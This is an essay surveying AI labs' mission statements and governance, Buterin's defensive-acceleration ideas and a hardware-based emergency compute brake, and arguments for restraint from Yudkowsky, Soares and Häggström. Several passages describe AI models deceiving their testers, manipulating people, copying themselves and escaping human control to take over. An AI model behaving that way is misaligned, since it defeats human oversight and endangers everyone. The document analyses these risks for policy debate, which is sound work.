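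The other deletions matter more. Every return from 2016 to 2023 mentioned safe AI, but the 2024 return did not. OpenAI also removed the statement that it was unconstrained by a need to make money, which would have been hard to defend after the restructuring. It doesn't seem to have explained these changes publicly. Altman's principles and the policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June both repeat the short mission without mentioning the longer one.

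### Google DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence

DeepMind's early mission had no safety condition. After Google bought the company in 2014, IBTimes UK reported that Hassabis wanted to "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else". In *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, Hassabis (2019) wrote that the company's mission since its founding had been to answer the world's biggest questions by "understanding and recreating intelligence itself". In the same post he mentioned safety research and said he wanted his staff to work thoughtfully and responsibly, but he made neither part of the mission.

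Google DeepMind later added the condition that AI be built responsibly. Its current mission statement, quoted in *Finding humour in AI*, a page about one employee's work, is "Our mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Elsewhere on its website, the company describes its staff as building AI "safely and responsibly". In *Responsibility & Safety*, it warns that AI could do harm unless people develop it responsibly, and describes an internal council that reviews its research and projects.

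"Responsibly" is too vague for employees to know from it whether some systems would be too dangerous to build, or who would decide. Hassabis, who heads the laboratory, has been much more specific in interviews, where he has discussed a coordinated slowdown and a mandated pause, so the mission statement is a poor guide to his views.

Safe Superintelligence, a newer company, has an even shorter statement. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, announced the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, according to Fortune (2024). On its website, the company says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The founders don't mention cures or abundance, or explain why anyone would want a superintelligence.

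The founders plan to improve capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". Taken literally, this is the strictest condition that any of the four companies has put in its mission. If safety fell behind, the company would have to stop improving its systems until safety caught up. But the founders don't explain how to measure whether safety is ahead. They also treat it as a technical problem that engineers and scientists will solve, and don't allow for the possibility that it has no solution. Their business model may help them keep to the condition, since they plan to avoid product cycles and short-term commercial pressure.

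### Anthropic's reasons for building

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from early on, so it can make profits but must name a public good that it will pursue. Its 2021 certificate of incorporation, quoted in Willison (2026), gives its purpose as "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement. Anthropic later changed the end of this statement to refer to humanity's long-term benefit. Both versions make benefit the goal and responsible development the condition. On its website, Anthropic (2026) gives benefit and safety equal weight, describing itself as dedicated to "securing [AI's] benefits and mitigating its risks".

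Anthropic made a longer case for its existence in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It expected AI to change the world about as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions did, perhaps within a decade, and it wasn't confident that this would go well. It said nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless, and concluded that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models.

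Anthropic gave several reasons for doing safety research on large models. Many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods don't work on small models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge their answers. Researchers also need to know whether a method that works now will keep working as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that researchers would need large models to show this convincingly.

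Anthropic admitted that safety-minded researchers could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, but said that if they were too cautious they would end up studying systems far behind the frontier. In 2023 it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing any version to the public.

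Because Anthropic didn't know how difficult safety would be, it described three scenarios:

- In the optimistic one, existing techniques are already largely enough to prevent a catastrophe caused by a safety failure.
- In the intermediate one, a catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- In the pessimistic one, people can't control a system that is broadly smarter than they are, "and so we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems".

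In the pessimistic case, Anthropic's job would be to gather evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could stop anyone from building dangerous AI. If making AI safe was extremely hard but perhaps not hopeless, the world might instead halt AI progress while researchers worked on the problem. Of the four companies' statements, Anthropic's most clearly allows for not building AI.

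People might not recognize a pessimistic scenario in time to respond. Anthropic warned that it might look like an optimistic one until very powerful AI exists. A model that passes even very hard tests could be safe, or it could be deceiving its testers. Anthropic hoped to tell the difference through mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what a model's internal computations do, and called this "a big, risky bet". Anthropic also said it should assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence otherwise, but didn't say how much would be enough. It planned to commit to safety standards for developing more capable models, and later did so in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

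An awkward consequence is that Anthropic might have to build something close to a dangerous system to prove that nobody should build one. A restraint-minded researcher would say that the danger of being wrong is reason enough to stop. Anthropic could reply that governments won't stop a profitable industry without better evidence. The two sides disagree about cause and effect, and about who has to prove what before development continues.

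Anthropic wrote in *Core views*, almost as an aside, that it "might prefer" AI progress slow enough for the transition to take "centuries rather than years or decades", but that it had to prepare for what it expected rather than what it hoped for. Many supporters of restraint would share that preference. The preference fits badly with Amodei's hope, a year later, for a century of progress in biology in a decade. Still, people can want medical research to go quickly and social upheaval to go slowly, and "might prefer" doesn't commit the company to much.

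*Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, states the company's mission differently, as ensuring that the world "safely makes the transition through transformative AI". The goal is a safe transition, and Anthropic describes safety as crucial to putting humanity in a strong position to realise AI's benefits. This reverses the order in the company's legal purpose. It also presupposes that the transition will happen, so not building transformative AI isn't a way to achieve the mission.

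Anthropic says in its constitution that it considers AI potentially one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and it calls its decision to build AI "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than leave that position to developers who care less about safety. The bet depends on the belief that others will build powerful AI even if Anthropic does not.

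Later in the document, Anthropic goes further and writes that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Carlsmith, who defends capability restraint in his own work, wrote significant parts of the section containing this passage. Anthropic thus agrees with many of its critics about what a better world would do, but not about what a company should do in the present one. This position is also convenient for Anthropic, which describes its commercial success as central to its mission and would not have that success if it did not develop advanced AI.

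### Which wording has legal force

| Laboratory | Date | Stated goal | Stated condition | Provision for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter | 2018 | AGI that benefits all of humanity | AGI must be safe | Stop competing with a careful rival close to AGI, and assist it |
| OpenAI, *Our principles* | 2026 | The same, with general AI in as many hands as possible | Minimise harm | Solve serious problems with others before continuing; no trigger given |
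| DeepMind | Mid-2010s | Solve intelligence, then everything else | None | None |
| Google DeepMind | 2026 | Benefit humanity | Build AI responsibly | None |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | A safe superintelligence | Safety stays ahead of capabilities | Implied if safety falls behind |
| Anthropic, certificate | 2021 | Improvement of humanity | Develop AI responsibly | None |
| Anthropic, *Core views* | 2023 | Learn how to make powerful AI safe | Avoid speeding up dangerous AI | Help to prevent development if safety is unsolvable |
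| Anthropic, constitution | 2026 | A safe transition through transformative AI | Avoid irrecoverable mistakes | Prefers taking part to abstaining |

The purpose in Anthropic's certificate has the most legal force of these statements. As Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explained, a public benefit corporation has to balance its shareholders' interests against its stated purpose. Anthropic's directors could probably defend a pause as responsible development. A permanent halt would be harder to defend, because giving up advanced AI for good would be inconsistent with the stated purpose, which presumes that the company will build it.

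In October 2026 Anthropic filed *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies must file before they can sell shares to the public. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in the filing's 318 pages. Anthropic told investors that it couldn't assure them it would achieve this purpose, and that advanced AI could pose existential risks if people didn't develop it responsibly. The newspaper's columnist found the warning remarkable, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had played the danger down. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which gives companies good reason to list every risk, so the warning isn't strong evidence of what Anthropic's leaders privately fear.

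Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust to help enforce its purpose. The five trustees have no financial stake in the share that gives them their votes. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors, and other shareholders elect three more in a vote the founders control with 51%. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said the trust could hold the company accountable on safety only up to a point. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule it. This arrangement protects the purpose from outside investors who want faster profits, but leaves the founders with most of the power to decide what "responsibly" means.

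The mission statement in OpenAI's tax returns has some legal force too. Willison notes that the tax authority can use it to judge whether the nonprofit still deserves its exemption. The shorter statement gives officials less to check. California officials may have more influence than the wording does. When OpenAI restructured, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he had "secured concessions" to keep charitable assets for their intended purpose and predicted that the company would prioritise safety, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*.

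The remaining statements have little or no legal force on their own. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", using the legal term for a duty to put someone else's interests first, but it named nobody who could enforce that duty. A rival that wanted the assistance OpenAI promised would have to negotiate for it. Safe Superintelligence ends its statement by inviting engineers and researchers to join, and its promise to keep safety ahead is part of the appeal. The statements can still matter inside a company, because people who joined for the mission may object when their managers ignore it.

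Claude's constitution is unusual because Anthropic uses it to train Claude, so a change in the wording can change how the model behaves. It doesn't restrain the company's directors in the same way, and Anthropic says it isn't a rigid legal document.

Anthropic also described its plans differently to the public and to investors. In 2023 it said publicly that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the 2026 filing, it told investors that it would not slow down alone, and that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones. Both statements could be sincere, because a company can regret a race and still plan to win it. The filing is better evidence of what Anthropic intends to do, because misleading investors about its business plan could lead to legal action.

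## Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, proposes defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in which people speed up technologies that protect them and spread power ahead of those that threaten them or concentrate it. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep together so that no company or government controls it. Buterin wants the benefits of technology as much as OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals do, but they all ask the public to trust a small group of careful people with a very powerful technology, and he would rather not depend on anyone's carefulness. He isn't a safety researcher at a laboratory, but he takes the field's warnings seriously and has even designed an emergency pause.

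### The manifesto Buterin was answering

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that everything good comes from growth and that only technology can keep growth going forever. He called the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine" and wanted people to accelerate it deliberately. He wrote that any slowing of AI would cause deaths, and that deaths a suppressed AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics" among the names of what he described as a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society. The first of his "patron saints" was @BasedBeffJezos, a pseudonymous leader of e/acc.

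Buterin (2023) responded a month later in *My techno-optimism* and agreed with much of this. He points out that the gains in life expectancy over the last century overwhelm even the losses from the two world wars and China's Great Leap Forward. He thinks the FDA is far too willing to delay drugs, and he complains that bioethicists treat 20 deaths in a failed experiment as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from delayed treatments as a statistic. Fear of progress has also done serious harm, since worries about overpopulation helped inspire forced sterilisation in India. He calls the cost of even a decade's delay "incredibly high", and he is uneasy about slowing down a single industry, let alone technology as a whole.

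Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about how people got these gains. London's air is clean and the ozone layer is recovering because people decided to fix them, the latter through an international treaty. Solar panels became cheap after decades of concern about the climate pushed engineers, companies and governments to work on them. New technology often repairs the damage from old technology, but Buterin says this takes deliberate effort and that the pursuit of profit won't automatically lead people to build the right things.

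### Why he treats AI as an exception

Buterin thinks many people dismiss fears about AI because they put it in the same category as the telephone and the aeroplane, which people were wrong to fear. He sees AI as a new type of mind that could surpass ours, as humans surpassed monkeys. A hostile superintelligence, unlike a war or a pandemic, might leave no survivors. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers gave, on average, a 5–10% chance that AI would kill everyone. Buterin calls the argument that AI could cause extinction speculative but notes that it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny.

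Buterin wants more for humanity than survival. When he asked people to name a story about superintelligence that they would like to live in, most chose Iain Banks's Culture novels, where humans live in comfort and superintelligent "Minds" run everything. He thinks the humans in these books are pets. He also doubts that people could stay in charge of a superintelligence just by giving it orders. If you were the legal slave of an eight-year-old, he suggests, you could eventually talk the child into signing a paper that set you free.

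He also fears what people would do with AI. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse to obey, and a robot army would remove that check. OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with 500 employees, and he worries that 500 people could similarly control a whole country.

Buterin's view is partly a prediction, but it also rests on a belief that people should go on making the important decisions. Someone who cared only about health and lifespan could be quite happy with the Culture, but Buterin would count even a future without disease as a failure if machines made all of those decisions.

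### Defence and the distribution of power

Buterin sorts technologies by whether they help defenders or attackers, and by whether they spread power or concentrate it. He connects the two because people who can easily defend themselves don't need a powerful protector. Switzerland, he argues, could afford to leave so much power with its cantons partly because mountains make it hard to invade. His essays contain examples of all four combinations:

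| | Spreads power | Concentrates power |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders** | Air filters, open-source vaccines, encryption | A tag on every person that constantly uploads video and sound for machines to check |
| **Helps attackers** | Cheap tools for designing new pathogens | A robot army that obeys one ruler |

He wants to accelerate the technologies in the top left cell, and looks for them in four areas. Physical defence includes infrastructure that still works when supply chains fail. Biological defence protects people against disease. Cyber defence protects computers when everyone agrees who the attacker is, while "info-defence" is for cases where people disagree, as they often do about misinformation. His favourite example is Community Notes, a system on X that displays a correction when users from across the political spectrum approve of it.

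The idea of favouring protective technologies is older than d/acc. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. A dangerous invention does less harm if protection against it already exists. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues at Oxford turned the idea into a principle for research policy. They wanted funders to favour safety technologies, which make a risky technology less harmful, defensive technologies, which protect people from it, and substitutes, which do the same job with less risk. Alignment research is a safety technology, and a narrow medical AI that makes a general one less necessary would be a substitute.

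Buterin describes d/acc as a "re-branding" of this idea with "a greater emphasis on liberal and democratic values". That emphasis changes which defences are acceptable. The tag in the table comes from Bostrom's scenario for how a world might survive if almost anyone could cause mass destruction. The tag would defend people, but it would also give whoever ran it enormous power. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, objects that the people in charge are often the source of the danger. Government-funded research may have started the COVID pandemic, he writes, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

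For the same reason, Buterin is wary of plans to give one trusted international project the job of building superintelligence. In nine social media polls, he asked his followers whether they would rather give one group a ten-year lead in advanced AI or delay it by ten years for everybody. The group was a company, government or international body, depending on the poll, and a majority chose delay in all nine. Michael Nielsen (2023) observed in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that people who follow a cryptocurrency founder are especially likely to dislike central control. Still, the results led Buterin to wonder whether a ban on extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with exceptions for medicine, might be more popular than licensing a few developers.

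Buterin doesn't expect competition between many AIs to keep power spread out. Andreessen believes markets prevent monopolies, but Buterin watched one program come to run more than 70% of Ethereum's network. Its share fell below 45% because people in the community worked to reduce it. He expects superintelligence to be even harder to balance, because the strongest AI could improve itself and leave the others behind.

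Buterin's preferred solution is for people to merge with AI. They would start with tools that take human input at every step, move on to brain-computer interfaces, and perhaps one day upload their minds. This would not reassure someone who opposes superintelligence because they want humans to stay roughly as they are, even if they share his wish for people to remain in control.

### How filters and vaccines could stop a pandemic

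Buterin's best example of defence is a world that has prepared for airborne disease. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone releases an engineered virus. Each infected person infects three others, each round of infection takes five days, and there are 1,000 cases before anyone notices. If nothing slows the virus and few people are immune yet, the sixth round, a month later, brings 729,000 new cases. Filters and ventilation that halved transmission would reduce this to about 11,000.

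Buterin imagines a further step in a story set in 2042, in which people carry air testers that beep when they detect the virus, and 60% of them then put on masks and stay at home if they are infected. If this reduces the number of people each of them infects by 70%, overall transmission falls by another 42%, and each case leads to only 0.87 new ones. The outbreak is then dying out, with about 430 cases in the sixth round. Without the filters, the same behaviour would lower new infections per case only from 3 to 1.74, and the sixth round would bring nearly 28,000 cases.

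Buterin also wants a vaccine available within a month of a pandemic's start. Clinics around the world would make it from open-source instructions, and people could take it as a nasal spray. With the filters already in place, those clinics would deal with thousands of new cases rather than hundreds of thousands. He likes this approach partly because it involves no lockdowns or vaccine mandates.

Filters work against airborne germs that nobody has identified yet, so they are especially useful against engineered ones. Fear of punishment may not stop an attacker, because investigators can't easily trace an artificial plague to its maker, but filters can make the attack more likely to fail. An attacker could respond with a more infectious virus, though. If each case led to six others, halving transmission would still leave three. The filters also have to be installed in buildings before the attack.

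### Liability and an emergency brake

Looking back on the first year of d/acc, Buterin wrote that the most compelling criticism had come from the AI safety community. The critics argued that if AGI was three years away and superintelligence another three, there wouldn't be time to build these defences, so governments also had to slow the dangerous technology down. Buterin admitted that he had offered only "vague appeals" on this point. He then asked what regulation he would support if the risk was high and superintelligence might be five years away.

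He had reservations about the most prominent attempt at regulation so far, California's SB 1047 bill, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek had since trained a model about as good as the best for a reported $6 million. He also thought that armies were the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence, and that governments would exempt their own armies from regulation.

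His first proposal was to let courts hold people liable for the harm their AI does. He would begin with users, because they decide how to use it. This would encourage them to choose systems that follow human instructions closely over ones that act by themselves. Since many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, companies that develop AI or offer it as a service would be liable too. He also suggested holding people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm. A biology laboratory, for example, would then have a strong financial reason to secure its machines. Since nobody could sue after human extinction, liability would help prevent it only if the fear of smaller disasters made people careful enough.

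If Buterin were convinced that this wasn't enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by roughly 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. One way would be to fit industrial AI hardware, but not ordinary laptops, with a secure chip that needs three signatures every week to keep running. The signatures would come from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. They wouldn't be specific to any device, so the signers would have to authorize all the machines or none.

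A cut of this size would leave between a hundredth and a tenth of the usual computing power. If every developer lost the same share and found no more efficient methods, a training run that now takes three months would take between two and a half and 25 years, too long to finish during the pause.

The all-or-nothing design would make it hard for governments to exempt their own armies. But it would also switch off industrial AI hardware that was helping to diagnose patients or design drugs, delaying some of the benefits Buterin wants. Because the chips need all three signatures, any one signer could stop the world's AI by refusing. That is a lot of power for someone who distrusts central authority to give three institutions. Buterin answers that the limits would at least apply to everyone equally. He prefers this to Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to win the race and then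 force China to accept restrictions.

A year and a half later, "Pacing the Frontier" asked for something similar, the ability to slow down if it became necessary. Buterin was still enthusiastic about technology, but he had included a pause in what he would do if superintelligence was coming soon. He wouldn't support an indefinite halt to technology, because he thinks somebody would cheat and get ahead. He also expects that anything a supercomputer can do will be possible on a laptop about five years later, so he would use a pause to prepare defences.

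### What people have built

Buterin was funding defensive technology before he had a name for it. In 2021 he used a large windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu to fund two organisations, CryptoRelief and Balvi. CryptoRelief later supported medical research in India. Balvi funds projects against COVID and other airborne diseases, on condition that they are open source. It has supported research on ultraviolet light that disinfects air, air-quality monitoring in India and Sri Lanka, the vaccine groups RaDVaC and PopVax, and EPIWATCH, which searches public data for early signs of epidemics.

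Entrepreneurs First, which helps people start companies, has run a programme called def/acc. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on the world's largest problems, promoted the programme before an interview with Buterin. In November 2024, Buterin, Hanson and Dourado's *d/acc closing panel* ended a one-day summit at an Ethereum conference. The summit's subjects ranged from biological defence to decentralised AI.

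Many of the successes that Buterin cites, including Community Notes and cheap solar panels, did not result from d/acc. He acknowledged in 2025 that the leading projects in most of its fields were proprietary, so the people doing the best work had not yet adopted his preference for open technology. The funding and meetings show that the idea has supporters, but nobody has measured how much it has improved safety.

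Its influence on AI safety researchers is hard to judge, because Buterin borrowed more from them than they have from him. Sandbrink and his colleagues had worked on the defensive part of the idea before Buterin renamed it. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin thanks Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of AI safety work, for their comments. This doesn't show that they agreed with him, and Soares's institute favours an international halt. The most detailed response came from Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute who writes about existential risk. He called d/acc "a terrific vision" but wanted it to go further before he would embrace it.

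### Defences that arrive too late

Most of the environmental successes in Buterin's first essay repaired damage already done. Londoners choked on smog before they cleaned their air, and scientists saw the damage to the ozone layer before governments agreed to protect it. People may not get a chance to repair the damage if a superintelligence escapes control. Buterin treats AI as an exception for this reason, and he wants pandemic defences ready before an outbreak. He proposes a defence against each attack he expects from a hostile AI, which might hack computers, release a plague or manipulate people, but a superintelligence might find a method that nobody has thought of.

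Nielsen's main worry is a version of this problem. He asks what would happen if there were "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilisation and that almost anyone could make once they knew how. He thinks d/acc is very sensible if no such technologies exist. If some do, the only protection may be never to discover them, and d/acc has no method for deciding what not to discover.

Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, returned to the dangers of new technology with the story of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. Since even the experts who built the device misjudged it, it's hard to be confident that anyone could recognise a recipe for ruin in time.

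### What counts as defence, and who pays for it

Many technologies help both attackers and defenders. A program that finds security flaws is useful to the person who repairs them and to the person who breaks in. Nielsen points out that many countries describe their nuclear weapons as defensive, and that a country could kill people by withholding a vaccine, though that doesn't make the vaccine a weapon. Buterin agrees that some technologies are hard to classify, but says that the same is true of "freedom" and that people still find it a useful idea.

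Buterin's reply works well for air filters, which are hard to imagine as weapons. It works less well for general-purpose AI, which could help design a vaccine or a virus. His preference for AI tools that keep a person involved at each step doesn't solve this problem, because that person may be the attacker.

Nielsen also asks how anyone will make money from safety. If you put a filter in your office, you protect people who never paid for it, so companies will build too few. He gives the example of COVID vaccines, whose makers received almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would have been better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Andreessen had taken a similar fact, an estimate that inventors keep only about 2% of the value of their inventions, as proof that technology is naturally generous. Nielsen's example suggests that when inventors keep so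 little, people can end up without enough of the technologies that would protect them.

Buterin's later proposals partly address this. Liability would make insecure equipment expensive for its owners, and he has designed ways to fund open projects that can't support themselves through sales. In one of these, deep funding, human jurors compare a small number of projects, and competing AI models extend their judgements to the rest. So far, these proposals provide far less money than is available for building more capable AI.

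### Open access and the statements of 2026

In 2026 Buterin spoke more often about the direction of AI than about particular defences. He argued in February that the push towards AGI often resembled the unchecked speed and scale that Ethereum was created to challenge, according to CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin outlines how Ethereum could play a key role* (2026). In his March talk *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (2026), he said he understood why people felt uneasy about a future in which AI automates everything as fast as possible, and that he wanted AI to be a bicycle for the mind instead. In May he discussed "sanctuary technology", which keeps people safe without taking away their freedom, in Buterin, Dew and Pande's *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (2026), an interview published by Andreessen's firm.

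Buterin made his most direct criticism of the safety-minded laboratories in December, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*. He was criticizing Plan C, a strategy in which these laboratories try to get ahead of developers they trust less and then push for a worldwide halt. He warned that this could put decisions about advanced AI in very few hands and make even the careful laboratories distrust one another. He wanted more people to have defensive tools and access to open-weight AI models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. He also proposed splitting model weights, presumably so that no single group would hold a complete system.

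Open access may help attackers faster than it helps defenders. Amodei fears an AI that can guide an untrained person through a virologist's work, and a developer can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Defenders have to protect every building against an attacker who needs only one working virus. Open weights could also undermine Buterin's emergency brake, because people could keep running smaller models on hardware that doesn't need the weekly signatures. He could reply that closed models leave everyone dependent on a few companies and governments, which may misuse the models or let them be stolen. Whether open or closed models are better depends on how likely you think a lone terrorist and a permanent dictatorship are, and which you fear more.

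Buterin has also sought an agreement that both camps could accept. Srugim's *הקריאה למאסק וצוקרברג*, an article on an Israeli news site, describes his appeal to Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg to use their social networks to promote international agreements on AI. He proposed that countries and companies agree in advance on events that would trigger a temporary halt, such as a global pandemic, a jump in unemployment from automation or signs that people were losing control of AI. Until one of these happened, development would continue as usual.

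An accelerationist who thinks the dangers are imaginary should expect the control trigger never to go off, and so would give up little by accepting it. Someone who thinks the dangers are real would get a halt when the evidence appeared. The two could sign the same agreement without settling who was right. A restraint-minded researcher might still refuse, arguing that by the time people can see they are losing control of an AI, they may no longer be able to stop it.

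## The case for restraint and the values behind it

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that governments should end the race to superintelligence now rather than wait for an agreed warning sign. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Yudkowsky has written about the dangers of AI for about two decades. They would want superintelligence if someone learned to make it safe. Other advocates of restraint hold that nobody may impose the dangers of superintelligence on people who haven't agreed to them, whatever the expected benefit. Someone with this view could accept proof that superintelligence was safe and still object to building it without people's consent.

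### A halt proposed by people who want superintelligence

According to Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, Yudkowsky and Soares think firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI are building software they don't understand, by methods closer to alchemy than to science. They argue that if this continues, one of the firms' models will become powerful enough to escape human control and will consume the earth's resources, killing everyone. *Book Review*, which is sympathetic, explains that the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, refers to building superintelligence under something like present conditions, with something close to current techniques. The reviewer would also put "probably" before "dies".

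Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, write that they would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. They dream of "wonderful transhumanist futures", in which technology takes people far beyond their present limits. Yudkowsky says he spent several years as an accelerationist before he recognised that alignment "didn't come free". He and Soares argue that humanity could take the time to build AI properly, so it doesn't have to choose between gambling on AI now and losing its benefits for ever.

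They wrote this for readers who worry about losing the benefits, so it may be partly tactical. But it also puts them at odds with allies who want no superintelligence at all, and Yudkowsky's account of his past makes it easier to believe they mean it. Their long-term hopes are close to Amodei's.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think alignment is fundamentally unsolvable. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, they argue that people are nowhere near solving it and, worse, can't reliably tell a real solution from a false one. Alchemists had the same trouble with turning lead into gold, but their mistakes didn't risk killing everyone. Many AI researchers hope to hand the problem to AI. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem the best human researchers can't would already be clever enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer.

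Yudkowsky and Soares would rather make people smarter. Researchers somewhat smarter than Einstein might notice their own biases and know when an idea was going to work. These researchers would still have ordinary human motives, although Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such a group might try to seize power. The two aren't sure the plan would work, and they want humanity to try other approaches too. Even the enhanced researchers might need decades to build a safe superintelligence. If it took 20 years to produce them and their work took another 30, many adults alive today would not live to see the result.

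*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes the halt they propose, with numbers they call guesses. The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations a developer could use to train a model. Developers planning to use more than 10²² operations would have to report their plans to a new international agency, which could refuse or interrupt the training. Using more than 10²⁴ would be illegal without a special exemption. Owners would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to a site the agency could inspect. At the speed the draft gives for these chips, 16 of them running continuously at full speed would take about a week to reach the reporting threshold and two years to reach the ban.

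Better training methods could make those limits useless by producing more capable models from the same number of operations, so Article VIII of the draft also restricts research into more efficient training and faster AI chips. Semafor reports that Yudkowsky and Soares want even Safe Superintelligence to close, although its founders promise to keep safety ahead of capabilities.

Lawfare identified three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. These are all questions about causes, and Yudkowsky and Soares treat them that way. They can understand someone who doesn't believe that a rogue superintelligence would kill us. They reserve the word "madness" for people who think it probably would and want to build it anyway.

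However, solving alignment might not be enough to make superintelligence safe. Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give people, which would make other dangerous technologies easier to create. An AI that does what its user wants could be disastrous if the user wants to start a plague. He thinks much alignment research brings catastrophic capabilities closer without making the world less vulnerable to them.

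### Häggström's taxi

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks you to imagine that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, and Häggström thinks Sam Altman had even stronger reasons not to release GPT-5, which was about to come out when Häggström wrote the paper. Nobody knew the probability of disaster, eight billion lives were at stake, and Altman, unlike the driver, hadn't asked the people he would endanger.

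The taxi comparison is less clear about the stakes, because GPT-5 could also do far more good than saving five minutes. It is stronger on the uncertainty and the lack of permission. Humanity survived GPT-5's release that August, but this doesn't prove the release was right, just as a safe landing wouldn't prove the taxi driver was right to jump.

Häggström doesn't demand zero risk, since even crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is 8,000 expected deaths, which he takes very seriously. But he doesn't treat the calculation as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. He also leaves out the future generations who would never be born. Counting them would strengthen his case, but he calls this argument "an impractical detour" when AI might, by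 2030, kill the people now alive.

Häggström borrows the term "Faust parameter" from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. It means the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept in order to continue developing AI. Aaronson set his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give his number, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. He also warns against applying a figure like 2% to each new model. If every release independently carried that risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

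A Faust parameter is a principled belief, while an estimate of the risk is a causal one. Two researchers who both put the risk at 1% could still disagree about whether to build the system, and no experiment would settle their disagreement.

Häggström thinks developers should have to show that a model's risk is small before they release it, and he thinks their current tests can't show this. Testers can't try every situation a model will meet, and if the model can deceive them, they can't trust the results. They also have to run the model to test it, which may itself be dangerous if it is good at manipulating people. He sees a precedent in the first nuclear test, in 1945. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and thought it very unlikely, but they wrote in their report that more work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead anyway. OpenAI similarly released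 GPT-4 even though it wrote in its report on the model that "further research is needed" on whether models could copy themselves and gather resources.

### What Häggström means by consent

In medicine, informed consent means a patient understands the risks of a treatment and can refuse it. In a later post, Häggström wrote that his paper insists on the importance of informed consent, but the paper itself says this medical idea doesn't suit large engineering projects. If everyone had a veto, almost nothing that affects many people could go ahead. Without a veto, people can't opt out, so calling the result informed consent would be misleading.

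The paper instead calls for "democratically legitimate collective consent". Häggström would want elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. He would want this even if better safety research made AI safe, because he expects success to throw the labour market into chaos and change every part of society.

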